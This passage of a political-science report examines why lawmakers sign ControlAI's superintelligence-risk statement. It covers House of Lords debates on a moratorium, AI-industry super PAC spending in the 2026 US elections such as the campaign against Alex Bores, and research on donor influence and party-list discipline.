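Peers used their freedom to do more than sign statements. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control, and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These requests went further than the British campaign statement.

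Nine of the twelve speakers from outside the government were on ControlAI's list by May. They had signed the same text, but they did not all share Fairfax's view. Goldsmith called for a ban until people know how to control such systems. Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, was more worried about dependence on American companies. She argued that AI would escape human control because of systems in which "no one is responsible", not because it suddenly became clever. Camrose, speaking for the opposition, wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and better international coordination, but did not ask for a ban.

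Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligence. Hunt had been a minister under Blair, Gordon Brown and Starmer. Like Dodds and Guilbeault, he had already put conviction before office, resigning from Blair's government in 2003 over the Iraq war. He was asking for far more than Labour's manifesto had promised, and so dissenting more openly than a Labour MP who signed the statement. No penalty is known to have followed.

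In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argues that AI companies are racing because each fears the others, so none will stop alone. He says governments want the military advantage, but each could lose control of its own weapons, which is in no country's interest. Hostile states have made treaties before, including a nuclear agreement in the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of countries have ratified. He thinks Britain could lead because it helped to negotiate such treaties and wrote rules for fertility treatment that other countries followed.

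Lord Markham, a Conservative, gave the main reply in the debate (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He said that North Korea had built nuclear weapons even though they require enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can see. Superintelligence, he argued, would be easier to hide, and whoever built it first would probably win everything. He concluded that Britain should not bind itself with a unilateral moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham's point about hiding is more damaging to Hunt's proposal because it applies to any treaty. Goldsmith had partly answered it on 8 January, when he noted that the most advanced systems depend on scarce chip-making machines and massive data centres, which governments could monitor. Whether Hunt's treaties are good precedents depends largely on whether that monitoring would work.

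The ten speakers from outside the government divided fairly evenly. Hunt, Foster, Clement-Jones, the Bishop of Hereford and Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, supported a moratorium or a ban, and all but Strasburger were on ControlAI's May list. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term while Donald Trump was president. Markham and Lord Stevenson of Labour opposed halting development. The two crossbenchers who spoke also opposed it in effect, with Lord Tarassenko saying he thought a moratorium would be unenforceable and Lord Patel saying that moratoriums do not work.

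The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that Britain would be safest if it became a global leader in developing and using AI. Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, describes this argument as a way of dismissing Hunt's request. Peers kept raising the subject. On 3 February Baroness Berger, another Labour signatory, asked when superintelligence might arrive. Lord Leong, a government whip, answered that some experts expected AI to exceed human abilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

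Eleven signatories, a quarter of the peers on the list, spoke in the two January debates. The same number of MPs co-sponsored the shutdown amendment in March. Speaking was easier than co-sponsoring, since neither debate could end in a vote and Hunt's allowed most speakers only four minutes. But the peers had made the case to ministers for a ban months before Sobel introduced his bill in the Commons.

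### What a peer's signature is worth

If a peer has almost nothing to lose by signing, the signature is little evidence of how strongly they believe in the extinction risk. Forty-four signatures from the Lords would then be weaker evidence of conviction than the same number from members of the House of Representatives, who may face a well-funded primary challenge for signing.

But around 94 per cent of peers have not signed. Many may never have read ControlAI's messages, and others may disagree or worry about their reputations. A retired judge or scientist who doesn't face election may still fear looking foolish to former colleagues. For such a peer, the harm from seeming alarmist (A) could be larger than for an MP whose voters have never heard of the statement.

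Other lawmakers may also give peers' names more weight because of the peers' expertise. Clement-Jones has co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI for nine years, and Browne and Butler have dealt with national security at the highest level. But few signatories know as much about AI itself, and both Goldsmith and Baroness Browning told the House that they were not experts. Tarassenko, an engineering professor who has worked on machine learning for decades, was not on the May list. The date of each signature could show whether well-known peers led MPs to sign, but ControlAI has not published these dates.

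## US campaign-finance records and studies of donor influence

Unlike members of the House of Lords, members of the US House of Representatives face frequent elections, and anyone with enough money can advertise against them. The decision rule represented this danger as p × d × V, which, with invented numbers, was large enough to stop the hypothetical House member from signing. The AI industry spent heavily on congressional races for the first time in the 2026 elections, and the campaign-finance records help to estimate p, the chance of an attack. They are less useful for estimating d, the damage an attack does, and they cannot show whether anyone refused to sign a statement out of fear.

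### How money could raise the cost of signing

US law limits gifts to candidates but not independent spending about them. In 2025–26 an individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, and corporations may not give to candidates from their own funds. A donor who objects to a lawmaker signing an extinction-risk statement can therefore withdraw only a modest sum, unless many others do the same. An industry's employees also do not always give as its leaders would like. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored one of the country's strictest AI safety laws, ran for Congress in 2026. *NY House District 12 Primary*, part of a tracker run by the AI politics publication Transformer, lists 122 contributions to him from staff at five technology companies, worth about $357,000. OpenAI employees gave $57,500 of that, while OpenAI's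 president was helping to pay for advertising against him.

Super PACs are a bigger danger, especially in primaries. Candidates in a party primary usually belong to the same party, so voters cannot choose by party label, and an advertisement may be most of what they know about a candidate. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom people chose in general elections, but they did find effects in primaries. An attack should therefore do more damage (d) in a primary than in a general election. The industry's main network concentrated on primaries because it thought money there had more effect on name recognition and on candidates' approach to AI policy, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million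 backing Graham, who lost*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

A group can also influence lawmakers by threatening to spend. If the threat keeps a lawmaker quiet, the group keeps its money. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who now runs a technology trade group, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that the committees are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, says in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* that the aim was to "intimidate" lawmakers "into not sticking their necks out on AI safety".

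Donors may also get meetings that other people do not. A member who hears often from AI investors and rarely from ControlAI may come to think the extinction risk is far-fetched. Money would then lower the member's conviction (C) without anyone making a threat.

### Spending limits in Britain and Canada

British and Canadian law restricts hostile campaigns against a single candidate much more tightly than American law does. The table uses the limits for the last general elections in Britain (2024) and Canada (2025), and current American rules.

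| Who spends | United States | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate | No limit | About £17,000 to £20,000 | Usually more than C$100,000 |
| A party fighting every seat | No overall limit | About £35 million | About C$35 million |
| An outside group, for or against one candidate | No limit if independent | £700 | About C$5,200 |

The British range for candidates is based on a constituency of 73,000 voters. The industry spent more than a thousand times as much against Bores as an outside group could have spent against a single candidate in either of the other countries. Britain also bans paid political advertising on television and radio, and neither country holds American-style primaries, in which an outside group can appeal to the voters who choose the party's candidate.

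These limits apply only around elections, so a company could legally run advertisements against an MP years before the next one, but voters would have plenty of time to forget them. British and Canadian donors who want to punish a signatory would probably do better to complain to the party's leaders, who can affect the MP's career. Such pressure would count as a party penalty (L) in the decision rule, and outsiders would find it much harder to observe than a television advertisement. Nobody has reported a case involving the AI statements.

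### The industry's committees

The largest network is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025. It supports a single federal framework for AI in place of stricter state laws, and its strategists say they support candidates who want a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an independent tracker, describes it as modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, with which it shares a strategist. In 2024 Fairshake spent heavily to defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio senator who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*. Many politicians concluded that opposing such an industry was dangerous.

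A few people supplied most of the money. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the total from these four and the firm Andreessen Horowitz at $125 million by November.

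Early reports exaggerated how much money the network had in hand. Fox News reported in *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* that the network had raised more than $125 million in 2025. The lead committee reported receiving $50.3 million in its Federal Election Commission filing for that year (FEC, 2026). The rest was presumably money that donors had promised or given to affiliated groups. The difference matters little for deterrence, since promised money can frighten a lawmaker as much as money already received.

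Leading the Future pays for its advertising through two other super PACs, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns by the AI-funded groups and found that the ads often did not mention AI. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement, while American Mission called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

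Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which was meant partly to counter state AI regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). The only totals available come from an anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which counted $1.9 million spent on state races in Texas and Illinois and described two further committees, with $45 million and $20 million, as dormant. Members of Congress had little to fear from these committees in 2026. Another group, Innovation Council Action, was supposed to spend $100 million supporting Trump's AI agenda, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of it spending on federal elections.

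### Money for regulation

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First to support candidates who want to regulate AI. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, does not have to name its donors. Anthropic has said it gave $40 million. Sledge reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the company stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. Even so, a gift for other work can free other donors' money for campaigning. In June the group claimed to have raised $80 million in all (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its employees also gave directly to the network's main super PAC, in amounts of up to $1 million (named in Transformer's *Public First*, 2026).

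By December, the network's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had reported spending $18.5 million on candidates, and its Republican arm, Defending Our Values PAC, had reported spending $7.9 million, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Network | Reported spending for or against federal candidates | Total it spent on the elections | Candidates it backed who were elected to Congress |
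|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $37.3 million | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races undecided |
| Public First | $26.4 million | More than $63 million, by its own count | 10 of 17 |

The last two columns come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated report published days after the vote. The gap between the first two columns is large, particularly for Public First. Super PACs must report advertising for or against federal candidates, but that figure does not include all spending on general AI advertising, state races and gifts to other committees. For example, Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind several AI bills.

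The committees' disclosures can also be uninformative. The Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint alleging that Think Big and American Mission each reported paying nearly all their money to a single newly created company, hiding who did the work. The complaint concerns suppliers, and the records of which candidates each group supported or opposed are still reliable enough for the purpose here.

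The two networks were small compared with other political spenders. Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 elections, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million. But a few million dollars can dominate a House primary.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person in the country. It is so Democratic that the primary was likely to decide the seat. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act in the state legislature. The version that passed the legislature required AI companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish safety protocols, report serious incidents and avoid creating an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, as Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*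 explains.

Leading the Future named him as its first target in November 2025 and began advertising the next month. Its first television advertisement accused him of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" to regulate AI, which it said would lose New York jobs and fail to keep people safe. It also said he was backed by groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive. Popular Information found that claim inaccurate. Some of his donors came from the effective altruism movement, which Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest. Another early advertisement warned of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation" (WYSU, 2026). Unlike most of the industry's advertising that year, these advertisements were openly about AI regulation.

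Spending rose sharply as the vote approached. Think Big had spent $1.2 million against Bores by mid-February, according to the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), and $4.2 million by early June. Its final total was $8.16 million (Transformer's *Think Big* (2026)). Supporters of regulation spent more than twice as much to help him:

- **Jobs and Democracy PAC:** $15.0 million. A report to the FEC gives $3.9 million as of 9 June, so nearly three-quarters of the money apparently went out in the last two weeks.
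- **You Can Push Back:** $1.9 million by early June.
- **Dream NYC:** $1.7 million by 10 June, in a filing with the FEC (2026).

These sums total about $18.6 million for Bores, close to the $19 million that Rogelberg reports. The two sides together spent about $27 million supporting or opposing him in one primary.

Bores came second on 23 June, losing to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39 per cent. There are good reasons to doubt that Leading the Future's advertising decided the result. Lasher was the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, put $10 million behind him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports regulation, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin thinks the backlash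 made Bores a contender. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, had noticed in November that being the industry's first enemy was helping him. The two sides later gave Transformer polls that contradicted each other about whether he was ahead, as reported in *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

Nobody can say how Bores would have done without this money. The attack probably lost him some votes, but it also brought him publicity and $18.6 million of help, so the net effect could have been positive.

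The industry's choice of target is more informative than the election result. It spent $8 million against Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, but nothing against Lasher, who was ahead of him, had co-sponsored the act and supported a halt to building data centres. After winning, Lasher said he would take his cues from neither AI company. Kovacevich similarly describes Leading the Future's warning as aimed at politicians who lead a push for regulation without the industry. Signing an extinction-risk statement is more like co-sponsoring a bill than leading it, so the fiftieth lawmaker to sign should be in much less danger than Bores was, though the first might not be.

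### How the candidates fared in November

Citation Needed counts $37.3 million of spending by Leading the Future's network across 50 races. Bores was the only candidate the network spent money to oppose, and it spent $8.2 million against him. It ran no negative advertising against the three named sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence. But their bill appeared in late September, after nearly all the primaries, so the industry could not have punished them in a primary before 2028.

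Both networks largely withdrew from the general election. They spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal filings. Leading the Future's 41 wins are therefore weak evidence of its power, since most of the winners were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The table shows the races that provide better evidence.

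| Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat, New York | $8.2m against, about $18.6m for | Lost the primary |
| Darline Graham, Republican senator, South Carolina | Leading the Future, $5.2m for | Lost in November |
| Jesse Jackson Jr., Democrat, Illinois | Leading the Future, $1.4m for | Lost the primary |
| Valerie Foushee, Democrat, North Carolina | Public First, $1.6m for | Narrowly won the primary; re-elected |
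| Manny Rutinel, Democrat, Colorado | Public First, $0.6m against his opponent, Gabe Evans | Elected |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat, Florida | Leading the Future, $0.3m for; Public First, $0.9m for his opponent | Re-elected |
| Aaron Flint, Republican, Montana | Leading the Future, over $0.5m for; Guardrails Alliance, over $1m against | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Jimmy Gomez, Democrat, California | Guardrails Alliance, over $1m against | Lost |

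Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC founded in June to oppose candidates favoured by the AI industry. AI-related groups attacked four candidates in the table who reached November. Three of them were on Guardrails Alliance's list or Public First's, and all three lost. The attack on the fourth, Bores, was over by June. In this small sample, candidates attacked for being too close to the industry did no better than one attacked for regulating it.

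Other factors affected most of these contests. Democrats won control of Congress, which would have hurt Evans, Flint and Graham whatever their views on AI. Graham's defeat is still remarkable, because Trump had carried South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, also reports that Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat in Ohio by campaigning on voters' unease about data centres. Brown was the best-known candidate Fairshake had helped defeat, and he was back in Congress two years later. If politicians learn what is safe by watching each other's elections, as Mayhew argued, his return should have reassured some of them.

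Advertising can also hurt primary candidates it never mentions. Al Olszewski ran against Flint for the Republican nomination in Montana, and a super PAC linked to Leading the Future spent $877,000 promoting Flint. "I got crushed," Olszewski told the Los Angeles Times (*'I got crushed'*, 2026) after losing by 30 points. Trump's endorsement of Flint probably mattered more than the spending. But counting only negative advertising misses this pressure. A member of Congress worried about a primary would fear a well-funded rival at least as much as a hostile advertisement.

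The records still suggest a lower chance of attack than the decision rule assumed. Public First backed 17 candidates for Congress, and Leading the Future advertised against one of them, or about 6 per cent. With p at 0.06 instead of 0.3, the hypothetical House member's expected loss falls from 6 to 0.06 × 0.2 × 100 = 1.2, and the member signs with a margin of 3.3. Even doubling p to allow for money given to rivals would not change the decision. However, the 17 are not a random sample of lawmakers who want regulation, and some had done little to provoke the industry. The decision also depends on what lawmakers believe p to be, and many will have heard about the Bores race without knowing how unusual it was.

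### Research on whether money changes conduct

The best evidence that donors get more access comes from an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings about a bill. All the intended visitors had donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a random selection of offices that they were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents. Of the offices told about the donors, 12.5 per cent made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, compared with 2.4 per cent of the others.

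The experiment randomized what each office was told, so the difference cannot come from donors being more persistent or living in friendlier districts. The difference rests on about a dozen meetings, so its exact size is uncertain. The experiment measured only access, so it cannot show whether donors changed anyone's mind. It is still relevant to ControlAI, whose American meetings have mostly been with aides. An AI investor with a record of large donations would presumably find it easier to meet members of Congress themselves.

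Research on votes has found less evidence of donor influence. In *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and voting in Congress. In roughly three out of four tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or seemed to move votes in the opposite direction from what donors wanted. Their own analysis found that legislators' votes depended almost entirely on party, personal beliefs and constituents' preferences. Contributors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, which makes money look more persuasive than it is. They also noted that companies gave little compared with the value of the government decisions at stake, though they should have given much more if contributions could buy votes.

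Their study has two limits here. It covers direct contributions, which the law caps, and it appeared seven years before the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision opened the way to unlimited outside spending. It also measures the money people gave rather than the money they threatened to spend. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, built a model in which an interest group threatens to fund a politician's opponent unless the politician supports its position. When the politician gives in, the group need not carry out the threat. Recorded contributions are then only the visible part of the group's influence, which would help explain why they are so small. If twenty lawmakers stay silent after watching an $8 million campaign against someone else, the official records include the spending on that race but not its effect on the twenty.

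The model shows that such deterrence is possible, but not that it is common. Researchers could look for its effects after *Citizens United*, which overturned bans on corporate election spending in about half the states and left the law in the others unchanged. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021) compared the two groups and found that states that lost their bans later adopted more business-friendly policies on matters important to corporations, with no similar shift on matters corporations cared little about.

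That is strong evidence that outside money can change policy, but the change may have come from electing different people rather than frightening incumbents. In *The Business of American Democracy*, Klumpp, Mialon and Williams (2016) found that the same decision raised Republican candidates' chances of winning state house races by about four percentage points. Some of the policy change must therefore have come from replacing lawmakers rather than silencing them. The distinction matters for AI statements because a campaign that replaces one legislator affects only one signature unless it also frightens the others, in which case it could affect hundreds.

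There is reason to doubt that Leading the Future's money bought much loyalty from the candidates it supported in 2026. The network spent over $2 million promoting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida, and he publicly supported state AI rules that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat it praised for fighting MAGA, called for "federal guardrails" after his election. Both men's positions fit the voting studies better than the threat model. But neither had been asked to sign anything, and a politician can support some regulation while avoiding the word "extinction".

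### Friendly money and hostile voters

Public First's spending weakens the case that money deters lawmakers from signing. Bores received more than $2 of help for every $1 spent against him, and a lawmaker who expected the same treatment could count on supportive spending to offset part of the threat. Kovacevich interprets Public First's strategy as an effort to make politicians expect its support if they lead on AI regulation.

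The protection may not extend to lawmakers who sign an extinction-risk statement, let alone a pledge to ban superintelligence. Public First campaigns for safety rules, transparency and oversight, but its best-known corporate donor builds the most advanced AI systems, and a ban would restrict that business. Amodei signed the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023, so his network has no obvious reason to object to the word "extinction". However, a member of Congress who endorses a ban could annoy donors on both sides. Guardrails Alliance might defend such a member, but it is only a few months old and has mostly attacked candidates the industry backs.

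Public opinion also worked against the industry. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, argued afterwards that members would fear voters on this issue much more than the industry's money. Two donors also pulled back. Brockman abandoned a planned gift of another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor Leading the Future had named, said he would not give again.

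Unpopular donors can still pay for effective advertising, as long as voters do not know who they are. Koltai found that both networks ran advertisements that sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the voters they were targeting. The advertisements often did not mention AI. A group that wanted to punish a signatory could attack the member over immigration without mentioning the signature. Ravi Mangla of the Working Families Party, whose candidates often face such spending, says attacks tend to backfire when voters learn where the money comes from. For that to happen, someone has to tell voters in time, and voters have to care enough about AI to change their vote. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues earlier in the year, and AI ranked 29th.

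One senator, Jon Ossoff of Georgia, spoke about extinction when attention to the campaign was at its height. He said in his victory speech that technology magnates were building bunkers while warning that their own AI risked human extinction. He had just won a six-year term, and a senator can say this most safely when the next election is furthest away.

### What evidence of deterrence would look like

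To show that money deters signatures, researchers would first need a statement for members of Congress to sign, and then a record of who was asked, when, and what each member answered. They could then check whether refusals rose after Leading the Future named Bores as its target in November 2025, or after he lost the following June. They could also compare members who are more and less exposed to hostile spending. A representative facing a primary in three months should be more reluctant to sign than a retiring colleague with similar views, as should a senator about to run compared with one who has just been re-elected. If all of them refused at the same rate, fear of hostile spending would be a poor explanation.

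Comparing members by exposure is also difficult because there are so few members. Suppose that 5 per cent of House members would sign if they faced no threat of hostile money, and that the threat halves this to 2.5 per cent. If half the House were exposed to the threat, about five exposed members and eleven others would sign. That gap is less than one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily arise by chance. Even if the campaign were perfectly recorded, a comparison within the House would probably not reveal an effect this large.

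State legislatures offer more people to study, about 7,400 nationwide, and the industry has been active there too. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked the super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and advanced through the June primaries. An experiment could ask thousands of state legislators to sign the same statement, first reminding a random half what Leading the Future spent against Bores. A lower sign-on rate in that half would be direct evidence that the threat of such spending deters legislators from signing, at least those who had not already been thinking about it.

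## Voting studies and party endorsements: list systems and party discipline

Hostile advertising, which members of the US House have good reason to fear, does little harm to a lawmaker on a closed list. Voters in a closed-list system choose between parties, so an opponent of one candidate would have to attack the whole party. People inside the party can end that lawmaker's career, because they decide who stands again and in what order candidates are listed. A party with this power can discourage its members from signing an AI statement, or it can sign for all of them, as the Bloc Québécois did in Canada.

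### What a party can take away

If a party expects to win four seats in a region, the fifth candidate on its list has little chance of being elected. In 1999 the British Labour Party placed Carole Tongue, a popular member of the European Parliament (MEP), fifth on its list for London. Labour won four seats there, and she lost hers. Hix (2004), in *Electoral Institutions and Legislative Behavior*, reports the allegation that Labour was punishing her for refusing to tone down her criticism of the media owner Rupert Murdoch, who had recently become an ally of Tony Blair. The French Socialists moved Jean-Pierre Cot down their list in 1994, allegedly because he kept ignoring instructions from Paris.

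Tongue's case is closer to signing an AI extinction-risk statement than a rebellious vote is, because her alleged offence was something she said in public. But nobody has proved the motive in either case, and Hix expected such demotions to be rare, because most members know what their party can do to them and avoid provoking it.

The type of list determines how much voters can protect a member from party leaders. On a closed list, voters cannot change the party's order of candidates. On an ordered list, they can vote for one candidate, but most accept the party's order, so Hix treats these lists as closed in practice. On a fully open list, votes for individual candidates decide who gets the party's seats, so a candidate whom the leaders dislike can still win if the party lets them stand.

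Parties also control positions inside parliament. In the Bundestag, each parliamentary group chooses its committee members and can replace them. A member without a group may speak in a committee but not vote there. Groups also control much of what members can formally propose. Introducing a bill takes the support of a group or of 5 per cent of the Bundestag, currently 32 members, so a German backbencher could not have single-handedly introduced a ban on superintelligence, as Alex Sobel did at Westminster. The same threshold applies to the *Kleine Anfrage*, a set of written questions to the government. *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Jünger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) is a *Kleine Anfrage* about AI systems that act autonomously. Its nine named members submitted it together with their whole group, the far-right AfD. Members can sign a campaign statement without such support.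 That could make signing attractive to a German member who cares about AI, or it could make the member seem to be bypassing their colleagues.

Parties in countries with list elections may be united for reasons other than the lists. A government that depends on parliament's support needs a united party under any electoral system, and can threaten rebels with an early election. British and Canadian lawmakers usually vote with their parties even though they are not elected from lists. To measure the effect of lists, researchers have to compare lawmakers who work under the same kind of government.

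### Votes in the European Parliament

The European Parliament allows this comparison because each member state chooses its own electoral rules, while all MEPs sit in the same chamber. The European Commission, the EU's executive, cannot dissolve the Parliament and does not need a permanent majority in it. Hix likens the arrangement to a US Congress in which every state uses a different electoral system.

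Each MEP answers to two sets of leaders. The European party group, such as the Socialists, distributes committee seats, speaking time and responsibility for reports on new laws. The national party controls whether the MEP can stand again. In Hix's model, MEPs who receive conflicting instructions obey whichever side can punish them more severely. MEPs whose national parties control their re-election should therefore defy the European group more often and the national party less often.

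Hix tested this on 1,031 recorded votes from July 1999 to June 2000. He excluded absences, MEPs who belonged to no political group, and national parties with fewer than three MEPs, which left 396,167 decisions by 526 MEPs.

| | With the national party | Against the national party |
|---|---|---|
| **With the European group** | 85.6% | 1.0% |
| **Against the European group** | 10.3% | 3.1% |

When MEPs sided with either their national party or their European party group against the other, they chose the national party 91 per cent of the time. This figure exaggerates the national parties' power. Hix defined a national party's position as the way most of its MEPs voted, so most MEPs were bound to be on their party's side.

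The comparison between electoral rules is more informative, and its results went in the direction Hix predicted. He estimated that the rules that gave MEPs the most independence made them over 30 percentage points less likely to vote against their European group, and about 20 points more likely to vote against their national party, than the rules that gave them the least.

Those totals combine three features of the rules, and the type of ballot accounts for only a small part of the 30-point difference. In the simplest model of votes against the European group, the ballot contributed about 8 points, local rather than national selection of candidates about 5, and district size about 20. Hix expected large districts to protect MEPs because a popular MEP could leave the party and win as an independent. But the largest district in his data was Germany, which elected all 99 of its MEPs from closed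 lists. Once Hix allowed for differences between individual parties, the effect of district size fell to about 6 points.

Even the smaller effects seem to apply to votes on which defection was already common. On average, MEPs voted against their national party only 4.1 per cent of the time. From that average, Hix's estimates imply that an open ballot and local candidate selection would together raise the rate to about 6 per cent. An open ballot did not have this effect where national leaders chose the candidates. Leaders who control nominations may therefore not need a closed list to maintain party discipline, which matters for Canada, where candidates need their leader's endorsement.

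Political disagreement could matter much more than the type of ballot. British Conservative and Labour MEPs all won their seats from closed lists in 1999, but the Conservatives were 33 points more likely than the average MEP to vote against their European group, while Labour MEPs were 11 points less likely. Hix attributes the Conservatives' behaviour to the distance between their views and those of the centre-right group they sat with.

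All these figures concern votes, which parties police more closely than signatures. A party's control of its candidate list should therefore deter lawmakers less from signing a statement than from voting against the party, unless the leadership has taken a position on the statement or wants a member to keep quiet, as Labour allegedly did with Tongue.

### District and list members of the Bundestag

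Germany's mixed-member system lets researchers compare district and list members of the same party. In *Behavioral consequences of mixed electoral systems* (2010), Sieberer found that district members deviated from their group's line more often than list members, though less often when they had won by larger margins. He and Michael Becher had earlier found no such gap in votes from 1983 to 1994, so district members do not reliably deviate more than list members.

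The many candidates who run both in a district and on a list may explain the mixed results. *MP behavior in mixed-member electoral systems* criticises earlier research for ignoring them. How a member won the last election is a poor guide to whose support they need at the next one. A district winner with a good list place can lose the district and still keep a seat, so they have a reason to please the people who assign list places, while a list member who hopes to win a district next time has a reason to please its voters.

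In *Mandate type, electoral safety, and defections from the party line*, Sieberer and Ohmura (2019) examined recorded votes from 1949 to 2013. They found that the incentive to defect was stronger for members who ran only in a district and could easily lose it. These members have no list place to protect, and they need votes from people who may dislike the party's line. Sieberer and Ohmura rejected both the idea that district members in general are freer than list members and the idea that running for both kinds of seat removes every difference.

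This finding probably applies only weakly to AI statements. Members in insecure districts defect to satisfy local demands, such as saving an army base or stopping a power line, but few districts have a view on superintelligence that differs from the rest of the country's. The data also end a decade before the 2023 reform, which made district members depend more on their party's performance and may have narrowed the gap further.

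### Germany's one known signatory

The only German supporter on ControlAI's page in April 2026 was Matthias David Mieves of the Social Democrats (SPD), the junior partner in the governing coalition. He first entered the Bundestag in 2021 by winning the district of Kaiserslautern. Sieberer's 2010 findings suggest that district winners should feel freer to act alone, but one person cannot confirm a pattern. On Sieberer and Ohmura's account, it would matter more whether he also had a list place to fall back on.

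Mieves is one of the SPD's specialists on digital policy. He and his colleague Johannes Schätzl proposed that Europe mobilise one trillion euros of private capital for AI, according to osna.fm's *SPD Demands Trillion-Euro Private Capital to Build Europe's AI Safety*. The proposal is compatible with the statement he signed, which describes many AI systems as benign and calls for a ban only on superintelligence. The SPD is not known to have endorsed or opposed such a ban, so his signature did not openly contradict his party. Colleagues often defer to a party's specialists, who may therefore risk less by signing than other members would.

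More Germans may have signed since April, but even the single signature is about what one would expect from such a small campaign. ControlAI had probably briefed only a dozen or two German lawmakers by March. In Canada it gained one named supporter for about every nine briefings, and at that rate the German briefings would have produced between one and three.

Lists would also have to deter signatures far more strongly than they deter rebellious votes to explain the gap between Canada and Germany. Hix's estimates suggest how much closed lists and central selection lower the odds of voting against a national party. If they lowered the odds of signing by as much, Canada's rate for named MPs would fall from 2.6 to about 1.7 per cent, which would mean ten or eleven signatories in a chamber the size of the Bundestag.

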